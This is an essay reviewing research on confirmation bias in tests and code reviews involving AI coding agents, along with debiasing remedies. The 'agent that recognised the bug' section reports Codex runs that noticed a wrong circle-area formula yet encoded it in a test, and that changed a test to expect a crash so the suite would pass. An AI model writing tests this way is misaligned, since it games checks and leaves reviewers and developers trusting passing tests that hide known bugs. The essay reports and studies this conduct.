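Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents mainly test happy paths. Their tests check what a function should do, but seldom what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. The mail example doesn't fit this description well, because it does check that the function leaves old messages alone. That test would be useful for a function that might process the same mail twice, but it is not enough here because a function that does nothing would also pass. The suite needed other tests to show that the function does something.

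GPT-5.4, running in Codex, did best, passing every required check on about 44% of the test-writing tasks. Newer models are now available, and results for the Claude Opus family rose with each release between August 2025 and April 2026. The benchmark doesn't show how ordinary developers would have done, so it is hard to say whether only agents have this weakness.

### Better inputs than human developers choose

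Comparisons with human tests are more favourable to agents. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) searched Python test files from open-source pull requests for typical edge cases, such as zero, an empty list or None (Python's "no value"). Agents' files contained an average of 0.62 kinds of edge case, compared with 0.32 in human developers' files. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the human developers' files.

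The method is rough. It finds an empty list written directly into a function call but misses one that the test first stores in a variable. It recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of an equal-sized sample of agent files, partly because it could not read a common style of Python assertion. Agents may therefore score higher partly because more of their files contained tests the method could recognise. Jhanglani and colleagues report that neither group tested negative numbers, but this result probably comes from a fault in the method. Python's parser treats −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the constant −1 finds nothing.

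Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers ran the tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three agents to write new ones.

| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs caught, all projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
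| Injected bugs caught, largest projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Listed edge cases covered | 88.5% | 84.1% | 71.8% | 46.1% |
| Tests that still pass when functions do nothing | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The agents clearly covered more edge cases and caught more injected bugs, though Codex had no advantage on the largest projects. The last row is close to the check that GPT-5.4's mail test failed. Human tests did no better on it than the agents' tests, so empty tests are not a weakness specific to agents.

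These results are compatible with the earlier ones because varied inputs don't guarantee useful assertions. A tester could run the leap-year function on 0, 1900 and 2000 and assert only that each result is either "true" or "false", and the faulty function would pass. Jhanglani and colleagues count exact comparisons as strong assertions, which doesn't solve the problem. By that standard agents and humans were nearly equal, at 85% and 88%, but the assertion that the mail function returned exactly 0 would also count as strong.

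The number of assertions is no better guide. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in human tests, but say mutation testing is needed to show whether the extra assertions catch more faults. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock replaces part of a program and returns values set by the test, so an assertion about its output may only check a value that the test supplied.

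Mutation testing can't reveal a bug that the agent has copied from the code into its tests. It injects bugs by changing the existing code, then checks whether a test fails. The test that asserts 1900 is a leap year would get credit for catching any change that made the function return "false" for 1900, including the correction. An agent whose tests recorded everything a program does, bugs included, would score very well. The agents' tests in this experiment may have caught more injected bugs than human tests did while also preserving more of the existing bugs.

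### Tests in real pull requests

In ordinary work, the agent may not have been asked to write tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also added or changed tests.

The researchers measured which changed lines the tests ran in merged pull requests from projects they could build. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. The agents' own tests ran additional changed lines in only 23 of the 64 Java pull requests that included such tests, and 136 of the 605 Python ones. In many of the other Java pull requests, the existing tests already ran every changed line, so new tests could not increase the number. In about three quarters of the other Python pull requests, the new tests ran none of the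 previously missed lines.

Error handling was the least tested part. Tests missed 81% of the new lines for catching errors in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure comes from just 43 lines. This agrees with the happy-path finding, but the study has no human pull requests for comparison.

The Python figures may exaggerate the problem. Tests also missed 58% of the new import lines, which Python runs whenever it loads a file, so many changed files never loaded during the test run. Some may have been scripts that nobody meant to test, and in some projects the test set-up may not have worked. Still, a fault in a line that no test runs will usually go unnoticed, so a reviewer may learn nothing about the change from seeing that all tests passed.

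### An agent that recognised the bug

Pasternak and colleagues also read the reasoning traces (the notes a model writes before it acts) from 675 runs of Codex on 225 projects. In 75 runs (11.1%), the agent kept a test with a faulty oracle. In 103 runs (15.3%), it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested.

One of the projects calculates the area of a circle. The agent noted that the code returned 2πr² where the correct formula is πr². But its finished test required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the true area is 4π. In another project, the agent expected a particular error message when the inputs were missing. Instead, the program crashed later while trying to subtract one missing value from another, and the agent changed the test to expect the crash.

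The instructions help to explain this. They prohibited changes to the program and told the agent to stop when the whole suite passed. An agent that found a bug could leave out the test that exposed it, but it could not finish with a failing test. Human testers can usually report the bug instead.

Pasternak and colleagues then gave the agent longer instructions on 41 projects, telling it to take expected results from a stated requirement or an independent calculation, and not to change them merely to match the output. The share of injected bugs caught rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. This share doesn't measure whether copied bugs became rarer, and the researchers did not report that.

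### Whether "bias" is the right word

Konstantinou and colleagues write that faulty code "biases" the tests a model generates. This is correct in the statistical sense, because they gave the same models the same tasks with and without the code, and the code shifted the results in a consistent direction.

Confirmation bias is a stronger claim because it requires the model to protect a belief that the code is right. The circle example counts against that explanation, since the agent wrote in its notes that the formula is wrong. EvoSuite, like any tool that discards failing tests, produces the same kind of test without anything resembling a belief.

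The 2026 experiment also roughly tests whether models defend their own work. Detection fell by about 13 points when the faulty code appeared alongside the task in a new conversation, and by about 12 when it appeared as the model's own earlier answer. If models were protecting code because they had written it, the second drop should have been larger. The researchers did not design the experiment to compare the two conditions, and a model might favour its own code in other situations. Still, present evidence supports using "confirmation bias" only to describe the tests, not to explain how the model came to write them.

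If an agent writes tests that confirm its own code because it can see the code or was told to finish with passing tests, changing the order of work or the instructions may help without making the model more sceptical.

### What a passing test is worth

The formula for a successful first run also applies to a passing test. Suppose that 80 of every 100 changes are correct and 20 defective, and that correct changes always pass. If 90% of defective changes also pass, 98 changes pass in total and 80 of them are correct, so a pass raises confidence that a change is correct from 80% to about 82%. With a stronger test that only 30% of defective changes pass, 86 changes pass in total, and confidence rises to 93%.

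| Share of defective versions that pass | Defective changes caught, of 20 | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 82% |
| 30% | 14 | 93% |

Adding more tests helps if they can fail for different reasons. Ten independent tests that each miss 90% of defective versions would together miss only about 35%, and passing all ten would raise confidence in the code to 92%. If all ten repeat the same mistake from the code, they provide no more evidence than one test, and confidence stays at 82%.

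*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages on top of their own earlier code, provides data for estimating how strongly a pass on the agent's own tests indicates correct code. Agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of the stages. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed hidden tests of the new feature, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. These figures imply that about 77% of correct stages and 70% of defective ones ended with the agent's tests passing. In the example, such a pass would raise confidence from 80% to only about 81%.

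Those figures also show that correct versions do not always pass. With r for the share of correct versions that pass, p for the initial confidence and q for the share of defective versions that pass, the formula becomes

P(correct given a pass) = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × q)

A pass raises confidence that the code is correct only if the tests pass correct code more often than wrong code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports both rates for test suites that four models wrote from the specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites passed a correct human implementation in only 30% to 56% of cases and wrong implementations in 16% to 87%. At Fable 5's rates (56% for correct code and 87% for wrong code), a pass would lower confidence from 80% to 72%. At GLM-5.2's rates (42% and about 17%), a pass would raise it from 80% to 91%. The rates for wrong code come from 7 to 20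 projects per model, too few to rank the models.

Hiding the code from the model can therefore cause false alarms, because tests written from the specification may require details that the specification leaves open, and so fail a correct program. If the agent instead adjusts the tests until its own code passes, it avoids these false alarms but may build its mistakes into the tests. The pass or fail result does not distinguish a correct expectation from one copied from the code, so for the leap-year function, someone has to read the assertion that 1900 was a leap year and notice that it is wrong.

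## What reviewers look for when they think a machine wrote the code

A code reviewer often has to catch a wrong assertion like that one, and may know or suspect that an agent wrote the change. This belief could make the reviewer more or less careful, or lead them to look for one kind of fault and overlook another. Comparing reviews of real human and agent code can't isolate the effect of the belief, because the code differs too. Researchers have therefore shown reviewers identical code with different authorship labels.

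### Human code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations while they reviewed code. Each participant had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files, which were about 77 lines long and presented as pull requests.

People had written all of the code, which the researchers took from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In two of each participant's four files, the researchers added comments stating that an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, had generated certain segments. Each comment gave a date and a prompt that could have produced the code. The seven segments were 2 to 25 lines long, and each was labeled for some participants but not for others, so the quality of the code can't explain any difference in how people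 read labeled and unlabeled segments.

Eye-tracking researchers divide reading into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot and the reader takes in what is there, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. Khojah and colleagues counted a fixation as a rest of more than 200 milliseconds. They used total fixation time to measure how long someone worked on a segment, and saccade length to measure how thoroughly they read it. Short saccades suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming.

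Participants spent longer on code with the label, but mainly when the code was complex. The label made almost no difference on short, simple segments. It added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 on a six-line segment with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on the most complex segment, which had 25 lines. Saccades were about the same length with and without the label, although many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

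Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers showed their extra care by spending more time on the code, not by reading it more closely. That conclusion depends on accepting saccade length as the measure of close reading. Someone who reads a function line by line twice makes eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but most people would call the double reading more thorough.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from believing that a machine wrote the code. Besides giving the code's origin, the label highlighted the segment and supplied a prompt to compare it with. Unlabelled segments had neither the highlighting nor the prompt. To isolate the effect of the belief, the researchers could have highlighted the same lines in both conditions and, in one of them, named a human author and included that person's description of the task.

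The biggest gap is that the researchers did not score which faults participants found. They had put faults into all four files, such as wrong variables and incorrect function calls, to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that they would not assess performance. The study therefore does not show whether the extra 15 seconds exposed more faults.

### Looking for the errors they expect

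Twenty of the 32 participants said they used the same criteria for all the code. The other 12 said they looked for different things when they saw the label, and what they looked for depended on how much they trusted AI.

Reviewers who trusted AI more expected few logical errors, so they focused on readability, coding conventions and consistency with the rest of the file. One test manager trusted AI code more than human code and said they paid little attention to the labelled segments unless they had time to spare. Reviewers who trusted AI less expected the code to work incorrectly and checked its logic. One developer thought that tests and automatic style checks usually catch human mistakes, but that AI code can pass both and still be wrong. This developer spent about two minutes on one labelled segment and later went back to another.

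This resembles a positive test strategy applied to finding faults. It is a sensible choice for a reviewer who has only ten minutes, if they expect the right kind of fault.

However, reviewing gives people little chance to discover that their expectation is wrong. Suppose a reviewer who expects only style problems receives the leap-year function that checks divisibility by 4. They suggest a better variable name and approve the function. As they expected, they found a style problem and no logical error, and the function will give correct answers for current dates until 2100. A reviewer who expects logical errors will tend to find some, and may also feel confirmed. Both can become more certain over years of reviewing AI code, even though their opinions differ.

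The evidence that expectations affect what reviewers look for comes from what participants said, and the same study gives reasons to doubt these self-reports. The eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference between people who changed their criteria and people who didn't. The test manager who claimed to pay little attention to labelled code spent more time on the two files that contained it.

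The label could also change how reviewers interpreted the same code. A game developer said they assume there is a reason when a person writes something strangely complex, but when an AI writes it, it just looks strange. The complexity may be a mistake in either case, so suspicion of AI code could be better than the benefit of the doubt that reviewers give to people.

### Checking the code against the prompt

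Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement, and their eyes moved back and forth between prompt and code as they checked that the two matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for. Two did both.

One label gave the prompt "Write conversion formula in python for interval celsius to kelvin". The function below it adds 273.15 to a temperature but returns an interval unchanged, which is correct because a difference of 10 degrees Celsius is also a difference of 10 kelvins. However, the function's description gives the conversion as Celsius to Fahrenheit. A reviewer can spot this mistake by comparing the description with the prompt, so checking against the prompt is a test the code can fail.

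Checking code against the prompt turns into confirmation bias when the reviewer takes a match as proof that the code is right. If someone half-remembers the leap-year rule and asks for "a function that returns true for years divisible by 4", the code will match the prompt but identify leap years incorrectly. The students in the Munich experiment who followed a flawed specification were in much the same position.

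How much a match between a change and its prompt should raise a reviewer's confidence depends on where the defects come from. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 changes are defective, that correct changes always match their prompts, and that the reviewer notices every mismatch. If 15 of the 20 defective changes depart from the prompt, 85 changes match and 80 of those are correct, so a match raises confidence from 80% to 94%. If only 5 depart from it, 95 changes match, and confidence rises only to 84%. As models get better at following instructions, more of the remaining defects will probably come from errors or omissions in the prompt, and a match will be weaker evidence that the code is correct.

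A reviewer who starts with the prompt also risks reading the intended behaviour into the code, because they know what it should do before seeing what it does. Khojah and colleagues did not count defects, so they could not test this.

Some participants avoided this mistake by questioning the prompt as well as the code. One engineer pointed out a discrepancy between the two and asked the author which they had intended. Another wrote in the review that the prompt was unclear. A reviewer of the leap-year function would also have to look up the calendar rule, because the prompt and the code match.

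### Earlier experiments with author labels

Researchers were already varying the stated author in 2020, when the machine was usually an automated repair tool, which proposes bug fixes without a language model. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten students six fixes for JFreeChart, a Java charting library. They randomly attributed three to a repair tool and three to an invented developer. The students had ten minutes to accept or reject each fix.

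The students spent about the same time on fixes labeled as machine-written (348 seconds on average) as on those labeled as human-written (350 seconds). But they looked more at the tests with the machine label and more at the changed code with the human one. Repair tools often produced fixes that passed the available tests without solving the underlying problem, so the tests deserved attention. But eye movements can't show whether a student was asking if the tests were good enough or simply trusting them. Trusting them would be riskier today, when the agent that wrote the code may have written the tests as well.

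This study did score the decisions. Students correctly judged 65% of the fixes labeled as machine-written and 60% of those labeled as human-written, not a significant difference. But with at most 30 reviews per label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

Bertram and colleagues also expected distrust to shorten saccades, as a sign of disorganised searching, whereas Khojah and colleagues read shorter saccades as a sign of careful reading. If the label had shortened saccades, the two teams would have interpreted the result differently.

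For *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) recruited 37 students to review 60 small pull requests in a brain scanner. Before each one, the students had five seconds to look at a picture of its supposed author, either a man, a woman or a computer avatar representing a repair tool. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. Different students saw the same pull request attributed to different authors.

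The students accepted 78.0% of the changes attributed to a machine, 79.7% of those attributed to men and 84.4% of those attributed to women. The 1.7-point gap between machines and men is too small to distinguish from chance with about 570 reviews per label. Most of the difference between machines and people comes from the higher acceptance of changes attributed to women. Later papers nonetheless cite these results as evidence that reviewers reject machine-written code more often. The acceptance rates don't measure how many faulty changes the students accepted.

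Other early findings on trust are mixed. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites experiments by Alarcon and colleagues in which developers trusted human-written fixes more, while Bertram and colleagues cite one in which student programmers trusted the repair tool more.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers worked on code from GitHub Copilot. According to a summary by Khojah and colleagues, those who knew the code's origin searched more and moved their eyes more often between code and comments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that this searching gave them more evidence to use in repairs but also increased their mental workload.

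### Experiments with errors to find

Larger experiments followed in 2026. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and it was labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

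The label could have changed people's decisions even if it had no effect on average. People who trust AI may have accepted more of its revisions while people who distrust it accepted fewer, cancelling out the difference. The interviews by Khojah and colleagues make this plausible, since the same label led some reviewers to check the logic and others the style.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, also found that an AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated code or its author. They showed 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, each with a message stating the author's rank, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior), and whether the author had used AI. The researchers think the label had no detectable effect because nearly all the engineers (97.8%) generated code with AI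 themselves. They did not check whether each engineer had noticed the label, so some may have missed it.

Engineers did rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior author had supposedly written it. This fits what some of Khojah's participants said, that they review the work of senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly. But the author's rank did not change how many comments the engineers left, so there is no sign that they checked senior authors' code less.

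Three of the four pieces contained deliberate bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on these, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They measured ratings and the number of comments, which don't show how many of the bugs the engineers found.

Labeling code by its origin is an indirect way to change what reviewers believe about its correctness, because people expect different things from AI. A direct experiment would be to tell some reviewers that a change is correct, tell others nothing, and count the defects each group finds. No published study of code review seems to have done this.

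The nearest equivalent is a study of code that researchers write to analyse data. In *There must be an error here!* (2025), participants worked with code containing the same error, which was randomly assigned to produce either an expected or a surprising result. They were significantly more likely to find the error when the result was surprising. The paper applies this to placebo tests, which are analyses where researchers expect to find no effect. If a coding error hides a real effect, the placebo test seems to have worked, so researchers are less likely to look for the error.

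A reviewer who sees a passing test suite or a working demonstration is in a similar position, because the output is what they hoped for. The comparison is weaker for a reviewer who only reads the code, since the experiment varied the result, not what people had heard about the code.

### Code that looks right

Reviewers can also form a belief about code from its appearance. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory of how agents affect review from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. A language model extracted practitioners' claims, and the researchers worked out by hand how the claims fit together. One of their main concepts is surface plausibility, which means that code looks clean and idiomatic. This look can suggest that code is correct, but it isn't evidence that it is. Practitioners write that polished code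 makes them less wary, so they read it less closely, approve it faster and miss more problems.

Clean-looking code from a human author may justify some extra confidence. Suppose that 80% of changes are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the defective ones look clean. A clean look then raises confidence that a change is correct from 80% to 90%. If an agent makes all its changes look clean, whether or not they are correct, a clean look is no evidence of correctness and confidence should stay at 80%. A reviewer who learned to trust clean-looking code from human authors will be overconfident in the agent's changes.

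The blog post *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* adds that people make errors in many different ways, so a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often catch them. A language model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so there are fewer oddities for a reviewer to notice.

In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, scepticism, a readiness to see AI code as suspicious, can make up for surface plausibility. People become more sceptical when they see a tool give different outputs from one run to the next. Sceptical reviewers read more closely and catch more, but they take longer. The eye-tracking results support only part of this, since the AI label made reviewers slower but did not make them scan the code more closely. The theory also leaves out the risk that a sceptic will reject correct code, which the experiment with 385 participants counted as a separate kind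 of error.

Practitioners also complain that they have to work out what the code was for. A human author can explain why they wrote a function a certain way, but there may be nobody to ask about an agent's code. The reviewer then infers the purpose from the code and judges the code by that purpose, which is nearly circular. Someone who finds a function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 could conclude that the task was to pick out every fourth year and that the function does this perfectly. A saved prompt helps because it records the purpose separately, though that record may be wrong.

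*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, similarly reports that respondents did not reject pull requests just because an AI wrote them. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

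These are all opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims to test. They warn that AI may have written some of the articles and threads, and that early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented. Thousands of people can agree that polish makes them less careful and still be wrong about how many bugs they miss because of it.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

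*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what reviewers did rather than their opinions, comparing 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same GitHub repositories.

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of those reviewed, by agents only | 57.63% | 52.93% |
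| Of those reviewed, by humans only | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Of those reviewed, by both | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Recorded human review, out of all pull requests | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing nearly the same share of human-written and agent-written changes, as the last row shows. Reviews by humans alone were about three times as common for human-written changes (third row), but the difference was mainly in whether an automatic reviewer also took part. If a project runs an automatic reviewer on every change written by an agent, none of those changes can count as reviewed by humans only, however carefully a person reads them.

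On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. Most of the rest counted as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism.

None of this can show whether reviewers are biased. A maintainer may read a change closely and approve it without a comment, which leaves no recorded review. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes, or for how each project organises its work, and they did not measure how many defects reviewers missed. Even a clear drop in human review would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that people trust agents too much, that they distrust agents and have another agent check first, or that they give agents simple jobs that need little review.

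Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem with their own GitHub data. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. That developer could count as an independent reviewer, since they didn't write the code, or as an author approving their own work. Agents' changes get independent review more often than human ones if the developer counts as independent, and less often if not.

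Trends over time are also hard to interpret. In the same data, the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both can be true if more people began reviewing agents' code while existing reviewers became less watchful.

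## What has been tried to make people look for failures

Asking people to find two rules instead of one reliably improves their results on Wason's number task, even without asking them to prove themselves wrong. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told participants that the two rules were called DAX and MED, and gave 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX. The experimenter answered "DAX" for any increasing triple and "MED" for every other triple, so the answers carried the same information as Wason's "yes" and "no". Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, put the usual success rate at about 20% for the standard task and over 60% for the two-rule version.

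Yet Tweney's participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, as Klayman and Ha point out. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and tested each with triples they expected to fit. Someone who thinks DAX means "increasing by 2" may guess that MED means "increasing by uneven steps" and try 2, 4, 7 to confirm it, only for the experimenter to answer "DAX". In Wason's version, the same triple is a negative test of "increasing by 2", which few people think to run. With two rules, it is a positive test of the guess about MED, so people's usual habit of looking for examples leads them to try it.

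Gale and Ball concluded instead that two rules help because they draw attention to the contrast between rising and falling numbers. They gave 43 psychology students the two-rule version, with exactly ten triples to try and one guess. They told 23 of the students that 6, 4, 2 was an example of MED, and 74% of these found the DAX rule. They told the other 20 that 4, 4, 4 was an example of MED, and only 20% of these found it. Students who found the rule had tried hardly any more triples with uneven steps than the rest (0.71 against 0.64 on average), but all of them had tried at least one descending triple.

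The example 6, 4, 2 is a strong hint, though, and 4, 4, 4 may have misled people, since some announced the rule "three different numbers". The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two labels are useless on their own, but it does suggest that people need help to think of a rival rule. A descending triple can't refute "increasing by 2", but it can give someone the idea that direction matters.

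A tester could do the same by making two lists, one of entries the exam program should store and one of entries it should refuse. Trying a mark of 140 then becomes a way to confirm the second list. This would not help someone who believes every fourth year is a leap year, because they would fill the list of ordinary years with 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### Changing one feature at a time

Direct instructions can also work. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) describes experiments from the 1980s in which people did better when advised to try triples they did not expect to fit the rule. In their own experiment, the researchers taught 60 people to list the features of an example and reverse them one at a time. They explained the method with shapes. If all the shapes in the example have straight sides, the person tries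 curved ones, and if those also fit the rule, straight sides don't matter.

Within three guesses, 78% of the trained group found Wason's rule, compared with 37% of 60 people without training. At the first guess, the numbers were 27 and 3. The trained people who succeeded took longer than the untrained ones.

One of Wason's successful students had worked in much the same way without any training. A tester could do so too by listing the typical features of 2024: it is even, recent, divisible by 4 and not a century year. Reversing the last feature while keeping the others leads to 2100, on which the faulty leap-year function fails. But the tester has to notice that feature and know that 2100 will not be a leap year.

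The training closely matched the number task, and people used it immediately, so the gain may be smaller in other work. But it was more specific than the encouragement the Oulu students received in lectures, after which all of them still favoured specification-consistent tests.

### Asking for both sides

Reviews of debiasing often cover tasks other than number puzzles. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) mentions an experiment on essays, reported in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008). Balanced instructions reduced one-sided reasoning in the essays from 50% to 27.5%.

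Wolfe and Britt asked 86 psychology students to read short arguments on a website and then write an essay for or against a compulsory two-year mathematics requirement. Nearly all the students disliked the proposal. The researchers told one group to follow as many or as few links as they wished and the other to read enough from both sides for a balanced understanding. In the first group, 23 of 46 essays contained nothing from the opposing side, compared with 11 of 40 in the second.

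All but one of the students opened at least one opposing page, and on average they opened about seven of the eight, so lack of exposure to the other side doesn't explain the one-sided essays. Many of those who knew their side in advance and had no balanced instructions took no notes on the other side. Only students who argued against the requirement, the side they agreed with, improved. The share of their essays that were one-sided fell from 56% to 11%, while it stayed at 43% among those who argued for the requirement.

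That is mildly encouraging for software, because a developer checking code they believe correct is also dealing with a position they agree with. But an essay counted as balanced if it included just one opposing argument. By a similar standard, a tester who ran twenty ordinary inputs and one invalid one would count as unbiased.

Kliegr and colleagues also cite studies in which slowing down and delaying judgement reduced confirmation bias. At Oulu, participants given an extra half hour mostly produced more tests of stated behaviour, so a delay may help only if people use it to reconsider.

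### Remedies proposed for software teams

Software researchers have recommended several remedies, with very different kinds of evidence.

| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller specifications | Experiments with student testers | Only one of two experiments in the same paper supported an effect of completeness |
| Training in reasoning | Comparison of puzzle scores between groups | The researchers did not train anyone |
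| Dividing test design among several people | Interviews with twelve testers | The researchers did not try it |
| Having colleagues review the test suite | The same interviews | The researchers did not try it |

The last two come from Salman and colleagues, who suggest that testers with different perspectives may detect more errors. How much this helps depends on whether the testers overlook different things. If each of four testers independently has a 20% chance of thinking of an unusual case, the chance that at least one will is 59%. If they all take their ideas from the same page of the specification, that chance could be close to 20%.

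A colleague who reviews a test suite has the harder job of noticing missing cases. Writing a short list of cases before opening the suite would probably make the gaps easier to see, but the interviews don't provide evidence on that.

Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, built prototypes on the code review tool Gerrit. One was a form for reviewers under time pressure, who the researchers thought would otherwise try to validate the code. It had several empty fields for solutions, to encourage reviewers to think of more than one, but participants still proposed only one. Another prototype led reviewers through the code author's explanations of the changes. Everyone used it and nobody skipped a change, but the researchers noted that it could bias reviewers' comments. They tested the prototypes for usability on eight people in total and left measuring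 their effect on bias for later work.

### Making people think before they accept

Some remedies interrupt people when they would otherwise accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these "cognitive forcing functions" to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. The best-known test with AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts that forcing functions reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on the AI, while explanations of the AI's answers did not reduce it. People tended to dislike the most effective forcing functions.

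The experiment wasn't about code, but one of the ideas is easy to apply to code review. O'Brien and colleagues describe such interventions as making people engage with the task before they see the AI's answer. For example, a reviewer could decide whether 1900 was a leap year before reading the expected result in an agent's test. Doing this for every assertion would take far too long, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends interrupting reviewers in response to signals such as a large generated change. It also warns that adding interruptions without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

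A less intrusive approach is to mark the parts of the code likely to be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that this can direct programmers' attention to errors. But in one study, highlighting words that the model had assigned a low probability did not change what programmers did.

There is little direct evidence on how to make developers more critical of AI-written code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which a platform put small, realistic bugs into the code an AI gave students. The data cover 2,636 sessions and 6,071 attempts to fix buggy code, some with injected bugs and some with the AI's own mistakes. The students also received feedback on the code, so fixing these bugs differs from suspecting a fault in code that seems to work. The study mainly compares the two sources of bugs, not students who had this practice with students who didn't.

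Professional developers also seem to lack remedies. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 46% of surveyed developers worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They offered helpful strategies for all of the most severe challenges except overreliance.

### Written scenarios against AI reviewers

If people find it hard to doubt code, a team could write down the required behaviour in advance and have a computer check the code against it. In *Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues for doing this with behaviour scenarios. Each scenario gives a starting situation, an action and the required result, in a form that a tool can run as a test. For example, if a list has ten items and each page holds five, requesting the second page must return items 6 to 10.

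Zietsman ran three small experiments, each on five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. In each, he compared prewritten scenarios with AI models that reviewed the code five times without a specification. The scenarios caught every bug.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, including a leap-year function without the century rule. Claude found all of them in every review, so current models can easily catch this kind of mistake. The second used bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, and Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five reviews of code that estimated interest rates between two known points, Claude missed the error in the estimation method, raised a concern about whether the data were sorted, and called the code correct.

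For the third experiment, Zietsman used four reviewers and more obscure conventions. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

| Subject of the function | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
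| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped times as the official rule. A second opinion from another model helped here, because Gemini had the rule right, but it didn't help with the diagnosis codes.

The scenarios got a perfect score, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were and aimed a scenario at each one, which Zietsman acknowledges was an unfair advantage. The experiments therefore don't show that people would have written those scenarios for code they believed correct. A developer who doesn't know the fuel rule, or remembers it backwards, would write no scenario for it or a wrong one.

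The comparison was also uneven because the scenarios contained the conventions, but the AI reviewers were not given them. In an early run of the second experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the conventions, and the reviewer checked the code against them. This supports writing the conventions down, but not necessarily as scenarios.

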